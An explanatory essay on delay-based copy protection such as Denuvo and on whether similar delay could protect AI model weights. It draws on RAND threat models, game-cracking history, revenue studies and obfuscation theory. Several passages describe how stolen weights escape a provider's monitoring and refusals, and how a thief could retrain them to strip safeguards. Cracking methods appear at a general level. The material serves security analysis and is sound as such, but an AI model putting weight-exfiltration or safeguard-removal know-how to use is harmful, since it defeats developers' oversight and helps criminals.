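# Whether delay-based copy protection can secure software and model weights

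## Local copies, served models and what an attacker needs

Copy protection, or digital rights management (DRM), is a set of technical measures that stop people from copying or running a program without permission. Makers of delay-based copy protection expect somebody to break it eventually, and try only to delay that until the product has earned most of its money. Denuvo, which many computer game publishers license, is the best-known example.

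AI developers have a related problem, because anyone who has a model's weights, the file of numbers produced by an expensive training run, can run the model with suitable hardware and software. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Others keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the model's outputs. Whether delay could protect the weights, as it protects a game, depends first on where they are stored.

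### Programs and weights as files

A program is a file of instructions for a processor and the data they work on. The machine has to read the instructions to run them, and anyone with full control of the machine can also read or change them. Copy protection consists of more instructions, such as a check at start-up that stops the program if it finds no licence.

The chapter *Copyright and DRM* in Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020) describes how software firms tried to prevent copying once microcomputers had created a mass market. Some programs checked for a dongle, a small device attached to the computer. Others hid a critical piece of code in a part of the disk that ordinary copying tools skipped. A product Anderson worked on in 1989 took a fingerprint of the machine's components and asked the user to phone a helpline if the fingerprint changed too much. Attackers defeated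 most of these schemes by going through the program with a debugger, a tool for watching code as it runs, and removing the calls to the protection routines. The resulting unprotected version is called a crack. A bypass instead deceives the protection and leaves the program mostly unchanged.

A weight file is a long list of numbers, which a separate program loads and combines with the user's input to compute an answer. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, gave terabytes as the typical size for frontier models, the most capable of their time. Because the file contains no instructions, it cannot check a licence. Any check has to be in the program that loads the weights or in the chip that runs it, and a thief with the bare numbers can load them with a different program.

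A thief who has the weights needs little else to use them. RAND named two prerequisites for abusing stolen weights: enough computing power to run the model, and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, which a thief might infer from the weights. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with a running cost of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of text, on average about three quarters of a word). Both models are long out of date, but the gap between training and running costs explains why stealing a model is more appealing than training one.

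A local copy is software or weights on a machine the user controls. A served model runs on the provider's machines, and users send requests and receive only answers. Companies have long sold a service while keeping the program. Anderson recalls the computer bureaus of the mainframe era, which calculated other firms' payrolls for a fee.

The provider of a served model handles every request, so it can log or refuse requests, close accounts, or replace the model. It can't control a local copy, whose holder can run the model unmonitored and train it further to remove the developer's limits. But a served model is still a file on the provider's disks and in the memory of its chips, and a thief who copies that file has a permanent local copy. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports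 about models from Meta and the French company Mistral. A game publisher therefore has to protect a file that attackers already have, while the provider of a served model tries to keep them from getting it.

### Who attacks, and what for

Casual copiers have no special skill. They borrow a friend's copy or download a crack to use the product without paying. In 1976 Bill Gates complained in an open letter that less than 10 percent of microcomputer users had paid Microsoft for its version of BASIC. Mild obstacles deter casual copiers. Many business programs displayed the registered user's name on the screen, which, Anderson writes, discouraged customers from giving copies to colleagues.

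Volunteer cracking groups are much harder to deter because the challenge attracts them. Anderson describes hobbyists who broke protection for sport and competed to put unprotected versions online as soon as possible after launch. Because they give these versions away, casual copiers don't need the skill to break the protection themselves. A scheme that would stop 99 customers in 100 can therefore fail against all of them once a single group succeeds.

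Criminal organisations want to make money, which they can do with software by selling counterfeit copies. With stolen weights, they could sell the file or run the model without the refusals and monitoring that hinder fraud and hacking. Insiders may also want money, or revenge, or something to bring to a rival, and they start with access that other attackers have to gain. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about a good deal, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

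A state attacker wants to gain a strategic lead or close a rival's. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study of how developers might protect their research techniques, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen weight file gives its holder a usable capability at once, without further research. A stolen training technique helps only those with the chips, data and engineers to apply it.

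RAND grades attackers by what a single operation has at its disposal, in five classes of "operational capacity" (OC), and its five security levels for developers follow the same steps. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions:

| Class | An operation comparable to | Time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
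| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources and far better access | Several months | Up to $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, with state resources | A year | Up to $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
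| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Attackers vary widely in ability. In its press release for the 2024 study, RAND gave an amateur less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing vulnerability in the software underlying a model, and the most capable state a chance of more than 80 percent.

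This scale suits served models better than local copies because it measures an operation against an organisation, in which the attacker has to get in, find the weights and get them out. A volunteer cracker skips those steps by buying the game. The cracker may spend only the price of one copy, and the work can continue for as long as anyone stays interested.

Many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. So the lack of reported weight thefts by states is weak evidence that states have not stolen any.

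### Detection, delay and response

People who guard buildings and vaults have long measured delay in minutes. UL Solutions, an American testing and standards company, certifies home gun safes this way. According to its *Residential Security Container Standard Revised* (2017), a safe at the lowest of three levels must withstand one technician with common hand tools for five minutes. The two higher levels allow two technicians ten minutes with more aggressive tools. A summary of the standard by the testing firm Intertek describes the ten minutes at the middle level as "net working time", so pauses do not count.

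Government vault doors are also rated by how long they resist attack. *GSA Approved Security Vault Doors*, a page from the US Department of Defense (DoD) Lock Program, gives ratings of 10 man-minutes against forced entry, 30 man-minutes against covert entry and 20 man-hours against surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace. Ten minutes of resistance is little protection unless someone is already on the way to stop the break-in.

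*Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (Rivera, Robinson and colleagues, 2013), a report from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes physical security as a race between guards and an attacker who must complete a series of tasks, such as climbing a fence and breaching a door. The attacker wins if the tasks that remain after detection take less time than the guards need to arrive after an alarm. Time the attacker spent before detection doesn't count, because the guards had not yet started to respond. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), a set of American training slides on protecting research reactors, therefore lists "delay after detection" as a design principle. According to slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2024), an alarm that no operator assesses is equivalent to no detection.

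*UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), a US military design guide, gives an example of this calculation. An intruder climbs a fence (8 to 10 seconds), crosses open ground, breaches an outer door or wall (1 to 2 minutes), breaches a hardened inner door (2 to 4 minutes) and works inside for 3 minutes. The total in the guide is 8 minutes 39 seconds. Suppose the guards take six minutes to arrive. If a sensor on the fence detects the intruder, they arrive more than two and a half minutes before the intruder finishes. With the same barriers but only a motion sensor in the last room, they arrive too late, because the intruder needs just three more minutes when the alarm is raised.

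There is therefore a last moment at which an alarm still helps, which Rivera and colleagues call the critical detection point. If the sensors up to that point work independently and detect the intruder with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the probability of interrupting the attack is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

Two sensors with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 give P = 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. If every p is zero, P is zero no matter how thick the walls are.

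Crackers can attack a local copy on machines they own, offline if they like. They can crash the program, restore it from a backup and start again without alerting the publisher, which may first hear of the attack when the finished crack appears online. The publisher can still sue, and Anderson notes that vendors detect large-scale counterfeiting by monitoring the serial numbers that customers register online, but the unprotected version is already out. Delay-based protection, like physical security doctrine, relies on a barrier, but no guards will respond, so the barrier has to last until the product has earned its money.

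The owner of a server can both detect intruders and respond to them. RAND observed that the size of frontier models makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. It recommended keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of monitored systems with access control, meaning rules on who may read the weights, enforced by someone other than the user. An owner who notices an intruder can revoke their credentials or cut the connection before the file has finished transferring. Noticing is the difficult part, because most of the advanced groups RAND had in mind persist for years before anyone discovers them. An undetected intruder can work as patiently as someone cracking a copy at home.

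### Delay and the cryptographic work factor

Encryption is a different kind of barrier, whose strength designers can estimate in advance. They estimate its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. A random 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, and an attacker who guesses will try half of them on average, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. A billion machines, each testing a billion keys a second, would need roughly five trillion years. Each added bit doubles that time and adds almost no work for the defender. The estimate is not a proof, because somebody might find a shortcut through the cipher, but cryptographers have spent decades looking for shortcuts in the standard ciphers. The estimate also applies equally to every key of the same length.

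The work factor measures only the difficulty of guessing the key, but copy protection usually fails somewhere else. In the basic DRM design that Anderson describes, the seller encrypts a film or song, supplies the key separately in a licence, and trusts the playing software to enforce the licence's terms. The key has to reach the customer's machine to play the file, and an attacker who finds it there doesn't need to guess it. Even with an excellent cipher, the protection can last only until someone finds where the key is in use.

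That length of time is not based on a calculation. Even for walls and doors, the data are limited. Rivera and colleagues report that budgets often limit tests to six or fewer repetitions, and many to between one and three. One customary method takes the average breach time, then subtracts half of it to represent a skilled attacker and adds half to represent a poor one. A laboratory can at least rebuild the same wall and repeat the test. But once people have broken a software protection, they know how to do it, so a second attempt would not be the same test. If their technique defeats every product that uses the same protection, with little extra work for each, security engineers call it a class break. The best available forecast of how long a protection scheme will last is how long it, or a similar scheme, lasted against the people who happened to try to break it, and one new technique can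 make that record useless.

Estimating the cost of a break-in does not solve this problem, because the cost depends on what the attacker already has. RAND gives the example of $500,000 to buy or develop a way of running code through the Chrome browser. A state that already maintains such tools pays only the marginal cost of using them again, which may be far less.

The usefulness of delay therefore depends on how long the protection will hold against likely attackers and how much value or danger is left when it fails. For a game, the remaining value is mostly in the copies the publisher has yet to sell. Model weights are harder to assess because they can stay dangerous after their commercial value has declined. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use "shelf life" for the time a research technique stays valuable to its owner, which ends when something better replaces it or a rival finds it independently.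 A model's commercial value probably declines in much the same way, but a model that could help a criminal break into a hospital's network last year can still do so if the hospital has not improved its defences.

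## The case for delay: protection that outlasts the selling period

Insomniac Games released *Spyro 2: Ripto's Rage* for the PlayStation in 1999, and crackers broke its copy protection in a little over a week. The protection on the studio's next game, *Spyro: Year of the Dragon*, lasted more than two months, and on the European edition it lasted a month longer. Gavin Dodd, the programmer who protected the game, did not think he could keep crackers out permanently, because as far as he knew they had beaten every technique anyone had tried. He wrote in *Keeping the Pirates at Bay* (2001) that he wanted to slow them down for as long as possible, because a large share of a game's sales comes in its first two months.

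### Two months for Spyro

The earlier game had checked only that the player was using an original disc, so a cracker only needed to remove that check. Dodd kept the disc check and added checks for changes to the game's own code. He scattered these through the program, where they were hard to find and could run at many points during play.

The game had four layers of protection, including the disc check, and Dodd designed most of them to take effect late. An altered copy seemed to work for a while, then began to lose the eggs and gems that players collect to open later levels. It might also crash in odd ways, and the European edition switched languages at random. If the game had stopped as soon as it detected a change, crackers would have known where to look. Dodd guessed that crackers seldom play a game for long before they release a crack, and several faulty cracks did come out. People who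 downloaded them couldn't tell whether the crack was bad or they had burned the disc wrongly. Some insisted that a faulty crack worked because they hadn't played far enough to see it fail.

Paradox, the group that eventually succeeded, found a way around the new checks without removing them all. Dodd was not sure how, but he suspected the weak point was the disc check, which ran only once because it tied up the disc drive for about ten seconds.

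Dodd wrote that most games make between 30 and 50 percent of their total sales in the first two months. *Spyro 2* had made about half of its sales up to December 2000 in that time, and *Syphon Filter*, another studio's mid-year release, had made 30 percent. He expected many pirates to buy at least their favourite games if they had to wait two or three months for a crack. The delay also protected the European launch, which came a month after the American one, when a crack of the American edition would otherwise have been circulating.

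The protection took one programmer three to four weeks, just under 2 percent of the programming time budgeted for the game. It also increased the time needed to prepare each test disc from about two hours to three, and it made debugging harder because debugging tools set off the protection. Even a small rise in sales would cover the expense, but Dodd had no measurement of any such rise and called the effect on piracy extremely difficult to measure.

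Dodd also thought that publishers would help one another by protecting their games well. Crackers have limited time, so every game that takes them a few weeks delays their work on the next. Difficult protection also attracts them (the cracking group Paradox publicly thanked the "Sony coders" for such interesting protection), but a group working on one game is still not working on another. Protecting one game delays work on others only if each needs separate work, which is why Dodd valued novelty and recommended new code even where the old code had done well. Publishers who license Denuvo get more specialised protection than most could write themselves, but they share it with every other licensee, and a class break, which defeats the protection in every game that uses it, would let crackers release all those games at once.

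Denuvo's makers had the same limited aim as Dodd. Goebl, a company representative, said in Game Informer's *Game piracy isn't dead but it is on life support* (2016) that the important thing was to secure the first weeks after release. He believed publishers quickly recovered the cost by turning pirates into customers, but his evidence was anecdotal.

### What a crack costs, week by week

William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, tried to measure the effect in a study that the journal *Entertainment Computing* published online in 2024. He studied 86 Denuvo-protected games released on Steam, the main online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Publishers seldom disclose sales figures, so he estimated changes in sales from the number of new user reviews on Steam and, for single-player games only, the average number of active players, according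 to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

Comparing the sales of cracked and uncracked games would be misleading if crackers chose their targets by how well they were selling. According to heise online's *Games*, Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings explained why some games were cracked sooner than others. TechSpot reports that he then used the apparently random timing as a natural experiment. If the timing is random, the difference in sales between games cracked early and games still protected is an estimate of the sales lost to the crack.

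The revenue a game lost to a crack depended heavily on when the crack appeared. WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024) reports that a game loses about 20 percent of its total revenue if the crack comes in the week of release, 5 percent if it comes after six weeks, and almost nothing after twelve.

Press reports of the study give different averages, but the numbers are compatible. Tom's Hardware's *Publishers face 20% game revenue reduction if Denuvo DRM is cracked quickly* quotes a mean loss of 20 percent when the crack comes quickly. HotHardware's *Study Claims Quick Denuvo DRM Cracks Will Cost Game Publishers Big Money* quotes a mean of 15 percent and a median of 20 percent for the revenue that Denuvo protects. (heise online presents the same pair as losses over the first twelve weeks, which does not match the quoted wording.) A game that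 goes twelve weeks without a crack keeps roughly the whole 20 percent. According to KitGuru, the protection usually lasted that long, so the median game keeps 20 percent. Games cracked earlier keep less, which lowers the mean to 15 percent.

KitGuru also reports that a crack reduced revenue by about 19 percent in each week. If that percentage applies equally to every week after the crack, the total loss is

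total loss = 19 percent × share of lifetime revenue still to come

A total loss of 5 percent at week six then means that about a quarter of these games' revenue was still to come (0.05 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 0.26). Dodd's games sold much more slowly. With 50 to 70 percent of their sales remaining after two months, a crack at that point would still cost between 9.5 and 13 percent of revenue, and the delay would have prevented only a third to a half of the loss. So the two months that Dodd won for *Spyro* would have been worth more to the publishers in Volckmann's sample.

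A simple formula roughly reproduces Volckmann's three figures. It is only an illustration and does not come from his study:

loss = 20 percent × 2^(−t/3)

Here t is the number of weeks between release and crack, and the loss halves every three weeks. For a game that would earn $50 million over its lifetime without piracy, the results are:

| Crack appears | Share of revenue lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|
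| At release | 20% | $10 million |
| After 3 weeks | 10% | $5 million |
| After 6 weeks | 5% | $2.5 million |
| After 12 weeks | 1.25% | about $0.6 million |

The first week of delay is worth about $2.1 million to this publisher, and the twelfth week is worth about $160,000. A scheme that reliably lasts a month therefore has most of the value of a perfect one.

How reliably protection holds matters as much as how long it holds on average. If a publisher has two such games and crackers break both after six weeks, it loses $5 million in total. If they break one at release and the other after twelve weeks, the average is still six weeks, but the publisher loses $10.6 million. And if price and ratings don't predict which games will be cracked early, a publisher has to pay for the protection without knowing which of these outcomes to expect.

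### How firm the 20 percent is

Reviews and player counts can stand in for sales only while their relation to sales stays steady. That is a reasonable assumption for most weeks in a game's life, but less so after a crack, because players talk about it. If the crack starts an argument about copy protection and buyers write more reviews than usual, the fall in sales will look smaller than it was. Player counts also include people who bought the game weeks ago, so they respond slowly when new sales drop.

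The figure for the week of release is less certain than the one for week twelve. Most of the 86 games remained uncracked through the first twelve weeks, so the estimate for very early cracks rests on a minority of them, and a few unusual launches could change it considerably.

The timing of cracks also may not be random. TechSpot qualifies that finding with the condition that a cracking group has to take an interest in the game at all. Dodd had hoped that only a few people would have the skill to crack *Year of the Dragon* and that they might take a week or two to get round to it, but he admitted that this was probably wishful thinking for such a high-profile game. If crackers turn first to games that would have kept selling well, the study underestimates the loss from piracy, and the true figure is above 20 percent. If they prefer games with a big launch and a quick decline, some of the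 decline that the study attributes to piracy would have happened anyway.

Whatever the exact figure, it is far below the piracy rates publishers used to cite. According to the news pages of the Swiss retailer Galaxus, Ubisoft head Yves Guillemot once put the share of illegal copies among PC games at 93 to 95 percent, and Marek Španěl of Bohemia Interactive reported that 97 percent of logins came from cracked versions. Both claims are more than ten years old, and nobody has verified them. Even if they were right, they would not contradict Volckmann, because most people who take a free copy would never have paid for one.

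Of 100 people who would have bought a game had there been no crack, 80 still buy it if the crack reduces sales by 20 percent. If those 80 copies are only 5 percent of all copies in use, the other 1,520 are pirated, and 20 of those, or one in 76, replaced a sale. A publisher that counted every pirated copy as a lost sale would overstate its lost sales by a factor of 76, but the 20 sales it did lose are still a fifth of the revenue it would have earned without the crack.

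The trade publication Game Developer reported that a cracker known as Bird Sister announced a year's break from pirating single-player games to see whether genuine sales would grow. A few days later, she wrote that her group was close to breaking Denuvo's copy protection.

### Games that lost their protection on release day

In 2026 crackers began to bypass Denuvo within hours of a game's release. They used a hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system, to give Denuvo false information about the machine. TorrentFreak's *Game Pirates Beat Denuvo with Hypervisor Bypasses* lists Capcom's *Resident Evil Requiem* and Pearl Abyss's *Crimson Desert* among the games affected. Denuvo barely delayed piracy of these two games, and both sold extremely well.

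*Requiem* sold five million copies in five days and six million by 16 March, according to Maruccia's *Denuvo removed from Resident Evil Requiem, improving performance over hypervisor-based crack*. It had passed eight million by the time of Capcom's report for the quarter to the end of June, according to VGC's *Capcom reports another strong quarter*. *Crimson Desert*, released on 19 March, sold two million copies on its first day, four million by day 12 and five million by day 26, according to Tech Times' *'Crimson Desert' Surges* (2026). An analyst firm then raised its forecast for the year from six million copies to eight million.

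These figures do not rule out lost sales from the bypasses. According to Maruccia, the PC accounts for about half of Capcom's game sales. Suppose that half of *Requiem*'s eight million copies went to PC players and that piracy had removed a fifth of PC sales. Without the bypass, Capcom would have sold five million copies on PC instead of four, and nine million overall. Eight million is a success either way, and nobody outside the company can tell from the total whether a million sales are missing. The 20 percent loss on PC would be only about 11 percent of total sales, because the other four million copies were sold on consoles.

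Other events can also hide the effect of a bypass. *Crimson Desert* had a mixed reception at first, and its daily peak of simultaneous players fell from 240,000 at launch to about 180,000 by day seven, according to figures cited by Tech Times. Pearl Abyss then released an update that fixed the most common complaints about the controls, and the number rose above 280,000 by day ten. Without a good comparison, researchers cannot detect a piracy effect of 10 or 20 percent in a sales curve with swings that large.

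A bypass is also less attractive to pirates than a clean crack. According to Tom's Hardware's *A brief history of Denuvo DRM and the new hypervisor bypass*, users had to switch off almost all of Windows' low-level security features and trust a stranger's program with complete control of the computer. Some people who would have downloaded a crack may have bought the game instead. A full crack of *Requiem* followed in April, after most of the early sales. Later in the year, a cracker broke *Phantom Blade Zero* less than a month after its release. eTeknix's *Phantom Blade Zero's Denuvo Protection Has Been Cracked* reports sales of more than four million copies across platforms, a figure that is no easier to interpret.

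The 2026 figures are more informative about the argument's first premise, that games earn their money early. Niche Gamer's *Crimson Desert tops 6 million copies sold worldwide* (2026) reports that the game sold six million copies in 83 days. Two thirds of those copies sold in the first 12 days, and the sixth million took about eight weeks.

Capcom's older games are a counterexample. PlayFront's *Capcom* reports that the company sold 23.81 million games in the quarter to June 2026, of which 21.26 million (89 percent) were older titles. *Devil May Cry 5* sold 1.29 million copies that quarter, seven years after its release. Capcom discounts its older games, so their share of revenue must be smaller than their share of copies, and few publishers have such a catalogue. But where sales last for years, the loss from a crack will not halve every three weeks, and protection that fails after three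 months leaves more revenue exposed than the formula would give.

### What paying customers put up with

A clean crack removes the protection for pirates, but people who paid for the game still have it on their machines. Dodd worried most about false alarms, in which the game would sabotage an honest customer's copy. He listed every place where the protection could act, sent testers to each one, and kept a switch that let him leave all of it out of the finished game.

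Denuvo also identifies the computer's hardware and limits the number of activations, according to Tom's Hardware, so someone who changes machines too often can lose access for a time. The game also has to contact Denuvo's servers periodically, and if those servers close, even a single-player game that depends on them may stop working. Tom's Hardware does not report that this has happened, but the risk is a problem for the publishers' argument because the servers are most likely to close years after the protection has stopped earning anything.

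Players' most common complaint is that Denuvo slows games down, which the company has always denied. In PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016*, it said its method left gameplay code untouched, with "no performance loss". Irdeto, which now owns Denuvo, told TorrentFreak in 2026 that its planned countermeasures to the bypasses would not compromise performance.

There is little independent evidence of how Denuvo affects performance, because a fair test needs two copies of a game that differ only in the protection. TechRadar's *No, cracked versions of Resident Evil Requiem aren't performing better* found no noticeable difference between bypassed and retail copies, but a bypass leaves Denuvo in place, so the comparison could not measure Denuvo's effect. *Resident Evil Requiem Denuvo Protection Fully Cracked Weeks After Release* (Ganesan, 2026) reports a YouTuber's later test, in which a fully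 cracked copy without Denuvo ran about 5 percent faster than the bypassed version and used up to 2 gigabytes less graphics memory. Some of that difference may be due to the bypass's hypervisor, which paying customers don't have. If the bypassed copy runs like the retail one, Denuvo lowers the frame rate for *Requiem*'s customers by about 5 percent, but that conclusion combines two informal tests on different machines.

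Copy protection can also lose the publisher money by annoying customers. A Rotterdam School of Management study, mentioned in RSM's *Studie*, suggested that games with Denuvo get worse ratings than games without it. Lower ratings don't necessarily mean lost sales, though, and publishers may protect different kinds of games from the ones they leave unprotected. The illustrative formula shows how long protection must hold to make up for lost customers. If it drives away customers worth $2.5 million from the $50 million game, it has to hold for about nine days to break even. At $5 million it has to hold for three weeks, and at $10 million it can never break even. A licence fee also increases the time needed to break even.

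Because Denuvo's benefit fades while the nuisance remains, Volckmann advised publishers to remove it after about three months. Tom's Hardware quotes him as seeing "little justification" for keeping it longer, and heise online reports that he thought removing it might win over customers who strongly dislike copy protection. In the example, a publisher that removes it at week twelve gives up at most $0.6 million. TechSpot names Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix among the companies that remove Denuvo months after launch, though KitGuru puts the usual wait at around a year.

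Removing Denuvo after three months would end the dependence on its servers and let later buyers play without the protection. It would do little for people who pay full price in the first weeks, because the protection is there to secure those sales.

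## The case against: a copy on the attacker's machine can be opened

Publishers who pay for delay and security researchers who criticise copy protection both expect it to be cracked eventually, but the researchers doubt that anyone can promise how long it will last. In *Denuvo DRM Cracked within a Day of Release*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2017) called Denuvo probably the best DRM system for games and added that crackers regularly broke it within a day. He had already compared making digital files uncopyable to making water not wet in a 2001 essay, *The Futility of Digital Copy Prevention*.

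Their argument rests on the owner's control of the machine. Encrypting the program doesn't help, because something on the machine has to decrypt it before it runs. A publisher can add code that watches for interference, and more code to guard that, but the owner can find and change all of it. Dodd's layers of checks held crackers up for two months because there was a lot to find, but all of it was on the disc they had bought.

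Anderson writes in *Copyright and DRM* that "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually" unless some critical code is kept where they can't copy it, such as in a dongle, on a licence server or in the cloud. Software firms learned this after trying many other methods. When some early Microsoft programs detected a debugger, they displayed a message saying that the program disk was being destroyed, then made the disk drive grind. Most makers of mass-market business software later gave up on technical protection, partly because it interfered with backups and partly because someone always published an unprotected version. IBM had decided in 1969 to rely on copyright law because it believed technical measures would burden customers without stopping clever thieves.

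Denuvo's makers could accept almost all of this, because Anderson's claim is about what happens "eventually" and they sell protection for the period before that. Their critics therefore need a stronger argument, either that no obfuscation can hide a program's secrets or that nobody can predict how long the secrets will stay hidden.

### The impossibility proof

An obfuscator rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to understand. A processor can run many programs that people can't follow, so a good enough obfuscator might hide whatever the publisher wants to hide. Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and five colleagues examined this possibility in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001).

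They first had to define a perfect obfuscator. Its output must do the same thing as the original program, without being vastly larger or slower. It must also behave as a "virtual black box": whatever an attacker can work out from the obfuscated code, someone else could work out just by sending the program inputs and reading its outputs. In symbols, for every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that

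Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] ≈ Pr[S^P = 1]

Here O(P) is the obfuscated code of the program P, and S^P means that S can only query P. The two probabilities may differ only by a negligible amount. A customer who owned such a program would learn no more from it than from using it on a remote server.

The proof constructs programs that no obfuscator can protect in this way. Choose two random secret strings, α and β, each k bits long, and write two programs:

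- C returns β if its input is α, and returns 0 for every other input.
- D takes another program as its input and runs it on α for a limited time. It returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose an attacker has obfuscated versions of C and D. The attacker runs D on the code of C. However heavily C is obfuscated, it still returns β on the input α, so D returns 1. If C is replaced with a dummy program, Z, that returns 0 for every input, D returns 0. The attacker can therefore always tell C from Z without understanding any of the code.

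Someone who can only send queries has almost no chance of telling them apart. C behaves like Z unless the input is α, and each guess at α has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of being right. D doesn't help either, because this person doesn't have C's code to give it. A program they write themselves passes D's test only if it returns β on α, which again means guessing k random bits. After q queries, the chance of having seen anything but zeros is roughly q/2ᵏ. For 128-bit secrets and a trillion queries, that is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷.

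So far the proof concerns a pair of programs. To get a single one, combine them into a program F with a switch, so that F acts as C in one position and as D in the other. An attacker who has the obfuscated F makes two copies, sets the switch differently in each, and feeds the first to the second. (The proof takes more work for circuits, which accept inputs of a fixed size, because F may be too big to fit into itself. The authors solved this by having the program help to evaluate C one step at a time on encrypted values.)

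If D instead returns α and β when a program passes its test, anyone with the code obtains both secrets, which fully determine F, while someone limited to queries still learns practically nothing. In a later plain-language essay on the result, Barak considers a weaker guarantee, that an attacker can't reconstruct the source code of any program that is hard to learn from its inputs and outputs. The counterexample rules out that guarantee too.

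The theorem rules out a general obfuscator that protects every program so well that having the code reveals no more than querying it. It does not rule out an obfuscator that protects some particular program this well. C and D were designed so that their code would reveal their secrets, and nobody has shown that a game's licence check resembles them. Some simple programs can hide a secret even from people who read their code. A password checker, for instance, can store a one-way hash of the password, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Reading the checker does not reveal the password unless it is easy to guess. The theorem also does not rule out obfuscators with a weaker guarantee than a virtual black box.

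### Indistinguishability obfuscation

The most important of these weaker guarantees, indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), comes from the same 2001 paper. It applies to two programs of equal size that give the same output for every input, such as one that computes (x + 1)² and another that computes x² + 2x + 1. After either program is obfuscated, no efficient attacker can tell from the resulting code which of the two it was.

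iO may hide very little. If every program that does the same job has to expose some secret, iO will expose it too. But no other method of comparable efficiency could hide more. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) recounts Goldwasser and Rothblum's result that, for efficient obfuscators, iO is equivalent to the best possible obfuscation. Any other obfuscator's version of a program does the same thing as the original, so once both are padded to the same size, their iO versions are indistinguishable. The iO version of the original therefore can't reveal anything that the other obfuscator hid.

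For years, researchers had only candidate constructions of indistinguishability obfuscation, whose security depended on mathematical assumptions invented for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of those assumptions. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction that relies on four assumptions cryptographers had already studied for other reasons. Two are that certain large systems of linear equations are hard to solve with errors added, either small errors throughout or large errors in a few places. The third is that very simple generators, in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits, can produce output that looks random. The fourth is that a particular problem is hard in a type of algebraic group already common in cryptography. Breaking the obfuscation would mean refuting at least one of the four,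 in the strong form the theorem requires.

Copy protection, which publishers can judge only by its record, has never had an assurance of this kind.

iO requires too much computation to be used in products. The Ethereum Foundation's *Privacy on the Blockchain* (2016) cited an estimate that one obfuscated multiplication of two-bit numbers would take 130 million years on an ordinary processor. It described a billionfold overhead as normal and often optimistic. At that rate, one second of computing would take about 32 years. After the 2020 result, Schneier's *Indistinguishability Obfuscation* (2020) praised the theory but said that simple calculations would still take several days and need enormous blocks of code.

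Size is a problem as well as speed. In one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew with the 10.92th power of the original's size, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*. Researchers later reduced this to the fifth power, so doubling the original makes the obfuscated version 32 times as large, down from about 1,900 times. Even at the fifth power, and ignoring constant factors, a program with a thousand elements would grow to 10¹⁵ elements, and a model with a trillion weights would grow to 10⁶⁰.

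Cryptographers have sped up these methods, which were extremely slow to begin with. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replaced one of the slowest steps with matrix multiplication, which they estimated was at least 2¹¹⁸ (more than 10³⁵) times faster. They still describe iO as "far from practical" because a different step now takes up most of the running time. Their scheme also needs a new assumption that others have had little time to attack. Unchained's *Vitalik Buterin Calls Obfuscation the Final Boss of Cryptography* reports that Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, reviewed the field in June 2026 and wrote that cautious settings give expected running times longer than the lifetime of the universe.

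This overhead may shrink. Buterin thinks researchers and AI tools could now reduce it by many orders of magnitude. Schneier compared iO with fully homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data that had gone from hopelessly slow to almost usable, and suggested that iO might take twenty to thirty years to make the same progress. In a comment on Schneier's post, the cryptographer Chris Peikert pointed out that homomorphic encryption had done so in a single decade. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* already predicts a tolerable overhead in its own specialised setting. Using iO on a game that has to draw sixty frames a second is much further away.

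### Copying a program without opening it

Even a perfect obfuscator wouldn't stop a pirate from copying the obfuscated file and running it, because the copy does everything the original does. *Uncloneable Cryptography* (2022) describes the general case, in which a pirate could duplicate an entire computer with the program installed, including its disk, memory and processor, and would then have two working copies. Buterin agrees, and thinks copying is the one thing obfuscation can't prevent on its own.

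A publisher could put a licence check inside the perfectly obfuscated program, where no one could find it to remove it. This would prevent a crack, but a pirate could still bypass the check, because it needs information from the machine, such as a serial number or the date, and the pirate can supply the same information a legitimate machine would. The hypervisor bypasses of 2026 worked against Denuvo in a similar way. To prevent this, the check has to depend on something the pirate can't imitate, such as a reply from the publisher's server or a key sealed inside a chip.

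Obfuscation would do even less against someone who steals a model in order to run it. They don't need to understand the weights, and an obfuscated model that answers every question is as useful to the thief as the plain file. Obfuscation might still help the developer, because it would make it harder for the thief to retrain the model and remove its refusals.

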